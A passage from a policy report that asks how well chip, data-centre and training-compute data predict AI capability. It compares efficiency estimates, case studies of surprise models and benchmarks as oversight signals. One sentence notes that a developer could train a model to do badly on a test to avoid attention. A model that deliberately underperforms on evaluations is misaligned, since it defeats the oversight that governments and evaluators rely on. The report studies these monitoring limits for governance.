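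Other methods give different rates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year. In image recognition, the compute needed has halved every 9 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

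At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute any model has used so far to reach each level, and includes gains from post-training. If the first model to reach a level used compute wastefully, later ones look like a huge improvement.

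The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column assumes 90 days of training at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Compute needed in two years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,000 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central | 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 900 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, low end | 1× | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
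| Ho, Denain and colleagues, high end | 50× | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 13 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16× to 60× | 4 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²² FLOP | 9 to 130 |

If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, the central rate, a run that would need 32,000 H100s now would need only 900 in two years, far too few for satellite analysts to look for. A fixed threshold would also go out of date quickly. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the central rate, that tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress.

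The faster rates are more relevant to a government that wants to know how soon others could copy an existing capability. They are less useful for forecasting progress at the frontier, since the first developer to reach a new level of capability has no stronger model to learn from.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from what developers know. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression has this form:

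log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). According to the regression, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%.

Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Differences between developers, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, explained 14 to 18%. Compute, release period and developer together left 47% of the variation in the full sample unexplained. Some of that remainder must come from fine-tuning, because 770 of the models are built on only 211 base models.

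At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences to training compute. They compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
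| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Particular features of the two models | −1.3 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, but this result depends on weak inputs, including the study's estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is based on a website's estimates. As of July 2026, Epoch AI knew of no training run larger than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The large negative number in the last row may mean only that GPT-4.5 used much less compute than the study assumed.

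The starting point also exaggerates the growth in compute. GPT-4 came out months before Llama 2 70B, was a stronger model and used about 25 times as much compute. If GPT-4.5 used at most 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grew no more than 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the study's figure is 5,000-fold. By the study's formula, a 25-fold increase adds 1.1 to the log-odds. Shared progress adds 0.7, so compute would account for around 60% of the combined increase.

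That is more in line with other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about fivefold for training compute and two- to sixfold for efficiency, which would make compute responsible for 47% to 70% of the combined growth. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates and still found that compute was the main source of frontier gains. But that version leaves out large proprietary models, the ones governments most want to know about.

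Developers' methods matter more for smaller models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of each operation as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Their estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers.

Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. The comparison ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a small model cut down from a larger one that also served as its teacher. Part of the fall is due to the study leaving out the compute used to train that larger model.

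### Why the next model is hard to predict

Compute can correlate strongly with capability across hundreds of models and still be a poor predictor of the next model's capability. Similarly, age predicts height very well across all children but hardly at all within one school class.

In the study, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. The regression predicts that a difference that large raises a score from about 23% to 77%. The next frontier model might use five times as much compute as the last, which would raise a score from 50% to only 63%.

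Differences in efficiency can easily outweigh that gain. Even after allowing for developer and date, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. If an official knew a model's compute, developer and release date exactly, and the formula predicted a score of 50%, the actual score would fall between about 35% and 65% four times out of five. In practice, the official would not know the compute exactly.

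Compute may be better at predicting the best result developers can get from a given amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an upper boundary to the scores of earlier models and tests it on later ones. The boundary had a calibration error of 2.2%, a modest improvement on the 3.6% for a boundary that ignored compute.

Pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text, does not reflect any later reinforcement learning, so ranking models by loss alone can put them in the wrong order. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much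 of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

Capability growth has also sped up without a matching change in compute. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Growth in chip sales was slowing in the same period. However, one of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

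The speed-up may have reached different companies at different times. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, an industry-wide compute trend would not have shown when either happened. The dates are uncertain, because Ho, Denain and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations wrongly found one 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

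### Where algorithmic progress comes from

If better algorithms work equally well at every scale, small developers gain as much from them as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found evidence that the biggest gains depend on scale.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To try to explain this gain, researchers trained small models, removing one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings together gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements combined reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9.

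The researchers then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

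Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so applying their results to a model like Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion, is a very long extrapolation. They also tested few improvements in training data and none in reinforcement learning. Still, if they are right, algorithmic progress may have depended more on growth in compute than on the passing of time. The table's estimates for small clusters would then be too pessimistic about a government's ability to monitor training, because a developer with 900 chips would miss many of the gains.

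*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In that case, capability would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. The paper adds that developers with fixed compute might start looking for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic researchers already do.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the benefit of many algorithms depends on scale but thinks this matters less for forecasts of the frontier. In his invented example, a method saves about 9% of compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% in one of 10²⁵. A company that compared new methods with those of ten years ago would greatly overstate its progress at a fixed scale. But Davidson expects that companies compare methods every few months, which is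 too short a time for growth in compute to distort the result much.

Recent data from OpenAI fit more than one of these accounts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithmic loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had saved up all at once. If so, new algorithms improved the models only when a larger run could use them. Someone tracking OpenAI's chip stock would have seen it grow throughout, with no sign of when the gains would arrive.

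### What a compute slowdown would do

Compute can also drive algorithmic progress by paying for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on this idea. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and that experimental compute is the only limit on how fast algorithms improve. Both kinds of compute had grown at a steady rate, and so had time horizons. From this they derive a simple rule:

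growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon, because training runs and algorithms both improve more slowly.

The researchers checked this against Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the theory requires, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this check decisive.

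They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down after about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Nobody has been able to test these forecasts because the projected slowdown is still more than a year away.

The weakest assumption is that researchers, human or AI, never limit progress. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for human researchers, halving compute growth cut growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast. AI researchers could change it far more, because their number and skill can grow much faster than a company can hire people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra research labour had already doubled the speed of progress without running short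 of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the argument that compute is a bottleneck, but that it could still become one later.

Many past algorithmic improvements took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so the researchers probably used more compute than his figures show, although they might have managed with less by using it more efficiently. He also found that the compute used for such work was growing 2.5-fold a year. Even so, a slowdown in chip supply would probably delay large training runs more than new algorithmic improvements.

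### Compute used after training

Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute on each task, called inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by five. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

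Such a model would fall below every legal threshold based on training compute. Ord argues that including inference in the threshold would not work well, because the same model would be above or below it depending on how someone used it. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites, so it is harder to spot in data on the largest data centres.

The rule has limits. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau that extra inference cannot exceed. The gains are largest on tasks where the model can check its answers, such as mathematics and programming. Ord was also writing when pretraining seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's recent losses show that it has not.

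The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested AI agents with different limits on the number of tokens they could use, and reports the results in *More compute, more capability*. On a set of narrow hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A government relying on tests with the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' hacking ability and how fast it was improving.

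Extra compute did not help on a benchmark of health questions, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. But the pattern in hacking and software tasks was consistent enough for AISI to estimate how many tokens longer tasks require. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

At those rates, the number of available chips limits how many agents can do long tasks at once. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A small group with a stolen or downloadable model might therefore manage a few difficult attacks, while a country with millions of chips could run many at once.

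## Past surprises checked against the compute record

Averages over hundreds of models can hide surprises, which are the cases a government most wants to get right. This section covers five surprises from 2024 to 2026 and whether an observer who followed chips, sites and training runs could have predicted each one from the information available at the time.

In 2024 an observer had less of that information than is available now. Company statements, press reports and research papers were available then, but Epoch AI's data centre dataset dates from November 2025, its chip sales data from January 2026 and its estimates of each developer's compute from September 2026.

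The table uses Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores from Epoch AI. The last column gives the time since another model first scored higher. The index did not exist when the earlier models came out, so their scores were calculated in hindsight. The scores also have margins of error of a few points, so a lag could easily be wrong by two or three months.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Months behind the frontier |
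|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 133 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 140 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 139 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147 | 3 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 153 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149 | 9 |
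| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | July 2026 | 154 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July 2026 | 154 | 7 |

### Colossus and Grok 3

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city. On 1 July xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year after training on 100,000 H100s. xAI switched on the supercomputer, Colossus, around the end of August and released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025.

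At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, fifteen times as many as GPT-4's training took. Anyone who read the news could therefore have worked out by early September that xAI, then a minor developer, could soon carry out one of the largest training runs in the world. That was five and a half months before the model appeared, and the announcement in June gave more than eight months' notice.

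This is a success for compute data, but an easy one. Musk had announced both the chips and the model they were for, so nobody had to find a hidden site or guess who was using it. US officials had no special advantage either. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting threshold almost exactly the size of Colossus, but the rule never took effect.

The cluster was also a better guide to the size of the run than to the quality of the model. Grok 3 scored 8 points more than Grok-2, enough to bring xAI close to the leaders. But DeepSeek's R1 had scored about the same a month earlier, from a far smaller cluster. A week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142 and which Anthropic has said took less than 10²⁶ operations. (Grok 3 also had a reasoning mode, which may not be the version behind its score.)

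The same signal worked less well the second time. Colossus 2 started running in October 2025 and became the first site to pass a million H100e. Judging by Grok 3, an observer would have expected xAI, by then SpaceXAI, to take the lead, but it fell from three months behind the frontier with Grok 4 to seven months behind with Grok 4.5. A model that makes full use of Colossus 2 may still come, though SpaceXAI now rents some of that capacity to its competitors.

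### Meta's chip stock

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of the year, six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. Meta may have bought fewer chips than it planned, but even Omdia's lower estimate of its purchases that year, 224,000, was more than twice the number in Colossus.

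At first Meta's models seemed to support this. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored within about a point of the best model. But in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, when Google's best model had reached 145. Someone who had ranked developers by their chips fifteen months earlier would have wrongly predicted that Meta would be near the top.

Part of the explanation is that about half of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems. The size of the training run was an even better clue. Meta's documentation gives Maverick 17 billion active parameters and about 22 trillion training tokens, so the usual formula gives

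6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's stock of chips had grown, but Llama 4 Maverick, the best Llama 4 model it released, took about a seventeenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This figure leaves out the compute used for Behemoth, a larger teacher model that Meta did not release. Meta published these details along with the model, so they explain why it disappointed but could not have warned anyone beforehand.

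The same warning sign appeared again in 2026, with more evidence to support it. At the end of 2025, Meta's new lab was using computing power equivalent to an estimated 1 million H100 chips, against 640,000 for SpaceXAI. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, scored about the same as SpaceXAI's Grok 4.20 from February. Its successor, released in July, scored the same as a model that DeepSeek released three weeks later. By September the top score had risen to 166, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was 12 points above Meta's July model.

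Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the official wanted to know. A regulator listing the companies able to train very large models would have been right to include Meta throughout, but an intelligence analyst who expected the next big advance to come from Meta would have watched the wrong company for two years.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

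In August 2024 DeepSeek's engineers had published a description of its cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. DeepSeek also had H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China without a US licence until October 2023. US licence records would therefore not have included those purchases.

DeepSeek-V3's technical report describes a run on 2,048 H800s that took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months. The published figures are consistent. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak 16-bit speed, the same chips could have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so their utilisation was 33%, which is ordinary. DeepSeek did not need a hidden cluster for this run, although it must have used other chips for its experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated at the end of January 2025 that DeepSeek had access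 to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

The most awkward calculation for the officials who were surprised uses only the cluster described in August. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.6 million seconds

That is a month, so four months before V3 came out, public information was enough to show that DeepSeek could carry out a run of V3's size even on its older chips. The error was assuming that a run of that size couldn't produce a model close to the frontier. V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American one, so an official who relied on either threshold would have had no reason to look at it.

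Site data would not have helped. Based on the H100 power figures given earlier, 2,048 similar chips need about 3 megawatts, far too little for satellite analysts to notice.

R1 also surprised people because it came out only 46 days after the full version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and scored just 3 points lower. Compute was a poor guide to how soon DeepSeek would copy the new method, because the reinforcement learning took far less compute than pretraining.

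DeepSeek's later models fit the compute record better. V3.2 was more than seven months behind the frontier in December 2025, and V4-Pro was nearly nine months behind in April 2026. A government that had judged DeepSeek by its chips would have been badly wrong in January 2025 and roughly right for most of the time since. This is what one would expect if a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back, though it doesn't prove that it did.

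### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The best model until then, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an ECI score of 130, and o1-mini scored nearly 137. Non-reasoning models were improving by 6 points a year, so the record rose in one day by 13 months' worth of progress at that rate. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has climbed by 14 points a year since.

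The ratio of 14 to 6 is larger than the 90% speed-up mentioned earlier because it compares two groups of models, while the 90% compares the best score before and after a change in trend. The ratio probably also slightly overstates the reasoning models' advantage, because the non-reasoning trend ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and nobody knows how quickly such models would have improved if developers had kept working on them as hard. Epoch AI describes a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast, based mainly on tests of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

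Compute data gave no sign that OpenAI would release o1 in September 2024. Growth in chip sales was slowing, and o1 needed too little extra compute to show up in outside estimates. The best public warning was a Reuters report in July on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, which aimed to make models better at reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures that show why even a perfect record of pretraining would not have revealed the gain in capability from GPT-4o to o1. In a comparison by Kaplan, which oaoage reproduces, both models had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. At the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken more than two and a half years.

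The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1, even though it came from a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o. Chip and site data are good for predicting large pretraining runs like that one.

Compute data became more useful once people knew that reinforcement learning worked. If it had taken less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a developer could increase it tenfold and still no more than double the total. An official who understood this in late 2024 could have predicted several quick improvements that needed no new data centres. By the same reasoning, the quick gains run out when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and further growth then depends on the supply of chips.

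### The 2026 acceleration

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. OpenAI calculated it on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

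loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

The average covers every token in the sample. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at METR, got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to 13 of the models, with the break in February 2026. The probability the models typically gave the right token rose by about 2% a year in relative terms before the break, and at a rate of 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the lines give a factor of anywhere from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

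Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss curve was flat until steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Some of this flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures adjust for this. If they don't, the change would hide some of the progress made in 2024, because the newer tokens tend to be longer and so harder to predict. Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI accepts that its sample was small. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the shape.

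The acceleration doesn't show up in test scores. The best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, which is still about 14 points a year. METR found no break in its own capability index either. Three of its researchers suggested in a December note that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens as they work on a problem. That skill improves benchmark scores but not loss, so scores could have kept rising while loss was flat. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

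There are three main explanations for the faster fall in loss.

**Delayed scale-up.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That fits gw's view that OpenAI had only just solved its problems with large pretraining runs. gw dates GPT-6.2 to five or six months after Spud, leaving time for another large run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers delayed scale-up the leading explanation.

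OpenAI may have started finding algorithmic improvements faster, perhaps with help from its own models. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP shows that a developer can advance without enormous training runs. A change in training data could also have contributed. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training text. Because OpenAI measures loss on code, a larger share could lower that loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

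**New clusters.** OpenAI's site in Abilene started running in September 2025. A three- or four-month training run that began there that month would have finished around the turn of the year, shortly before GPT-5.3 came out in February. The dates fit, but that is weak evidence that the model was trained there when a developer has many sites and releases many models.

A rough calculation suggests that compute can't fully explain the fall in loss of about 0.12 between February and November 2026. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4.5 took three times as much compute, a fall of 0.12 would take a hundredfold increase. Three is probably too low, and a higher figure would make the required increase even larger. OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and it could also have given a single run a much larger share of its chips. Compute may therefore explain a good part of the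 fall, but better algorithms or data probably explain some of it too. This estimate relies on one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 may have been unusually inefficient.

Anthropic's record fits gw's account better than it fits a general acceleration in algorithms. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a problem of its own and solved it. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training FLOP, which would be the best way to identify the cause. If the new models lay on the same line as the old ones, the cause would be compute, and if they lay well below it, the cause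 would be algorithms or data.

What chip and site data showed in 2025 depended on the level of detail. Worldwide, nothing unusual happened, and chip sales grew more slowly than the year before. Individual developers' compute was growing much faster, with OpenAI's increasing 4.5-fold. Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic reached 300,000 H100e in June, and Colossus 2 followed Abilene in October.

Most of this became public late. Epoch AI's first data centre dataset, in November 2025, gave about three months' notice that much larger runs were possible. OpenAI published its power capacity in January 2026, a few weeks before the change in trend. An official could not have learned from any of this whether OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining. Outsiders could not see the acceleration itself for nine months, until OpenAI chose to publish its losses.

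### Hits, misses and false alarms

| Episode | What compute data showed beforehand | Who could see it | How early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus and Grok 3 | A cluster big enough for one of the largest runs yet | Anyone | 5 to 8 months | Hit on the size of the run, less so on the model's rank |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | One of the largest chip stocks in the world | Anyone | 15 months before Llama 4 | False alarm, if taken as a forecast of leadership |
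| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Enough chips for a run of V3's size | Anyone who read DeepSeek's papers | 4 months | Partial miss, because few expected so much from so small a run |
| Reasoning models | Nothing | Nobody outside OpenAI | None | Miss |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | Large new sites, but no change in world chip sales | Readers of Epoch AI's site data | About 3 months | Hit on capacity, miss on timing |

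This table cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because it lists episodes that people remember, and people remember surprises. It omits unremarkable successes, such as every quarter in which a developer with few chips released a weak model, and unnoticed false alarms, such as clusters that nobody connected with any particular model.

The five cases are also not independent. R1 used an approach that o1 had just shown to work, and the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss covers the same period as the rise of reasoning models. The verdicts also depend on the question, since Meta is a hit for a regulator but a false alarm for a forecaster. Even five cases drawn at random would give only a very rough estimate of the true hit rate. If one were a clear hit, the 95% interval would run from under 1% to about 72%.

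To measure the error rate properly, an analyst would have to write the forecasts down in advance. For each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data centre dataset, the analyst could record before it opened who would use it, how large a training run it would support and how well the resulting model should score. To count misses, the analyst would separately list every large jump in capability and check whether any of those forecasts had predicted it.

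## Compute compared with benchmarks, investment and hiring

Chip and site data gave no warning of reasoning models, and for two years they made Meta look like a likely leader. An official might reasonably ask whether the main alternatives would have done better: test scores, spending, job advertisements and developers' internal measurements. To compare these with compute data, a government needs to know how early each signal comes, which developers it covers, how large its errors are and how easily a company could fake it. It also needs to know whether the signal shows who is building a model, when the model will arrive or how capable it will be.

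### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are the most direct public evidence of what a model can do. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A government could not have learned this from any estimate of the model's training compute.

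Benchmarks can only be run on a finished model, so they give no advance warning of a model that sets a new record. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that measurements may come some time after a model's release and that METR doesn't measure every model. But a record does give warning that other developers' models may soon reach the same level. The DeepSeek, Meta and xAI models discussed earlier were one to nine months behind the frontier, so if the best model gains a dangerous skill today, several others may have it within a year.

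Anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download, including a Chinese one, without the developer's help. The main gap is unreleased models, which outsiders can't test on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the company's recent internal models make that argument untenable. Including them raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier one.

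Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Ho and colleagues point out that models now pass quickly through the range of scores in which a benchmark can tell them apart. Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers wrote after models had mastered an older exam. The best score on the new exam rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

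METR's time horizons have the same problem. METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR's tasks could measure. As models approached that limit, the results depended more on the analysts' choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

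*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

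Longer tasks take a lot of work to calibrate, because METR rates their difficulty by how long people take. Timing three people on each of 100 week-long tasks would take 300 weeks of skilled work. A team of ten would need about seven months, and time horizons had been doubling every four months. Open-ended tasks also need experts to mark the answers.

METR's existing time horizons are better for measuring growth than a model's exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

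Even a correct time horizon is easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

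Developers can also manipulate test results. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention could still train a model to do badly on the test.

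Despite these faults, benchmarks showed the latest change quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, 8 points above September's record and, according to Bogaart and colleagues, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. Since December 2025 the best score has risen by 19 points, a rate of about 21 a year, up from 14. Officials could see this within days of the release, whereas they waited nine months to see the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

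### Capital spending and financing

Companies need funding before they can buy chips. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

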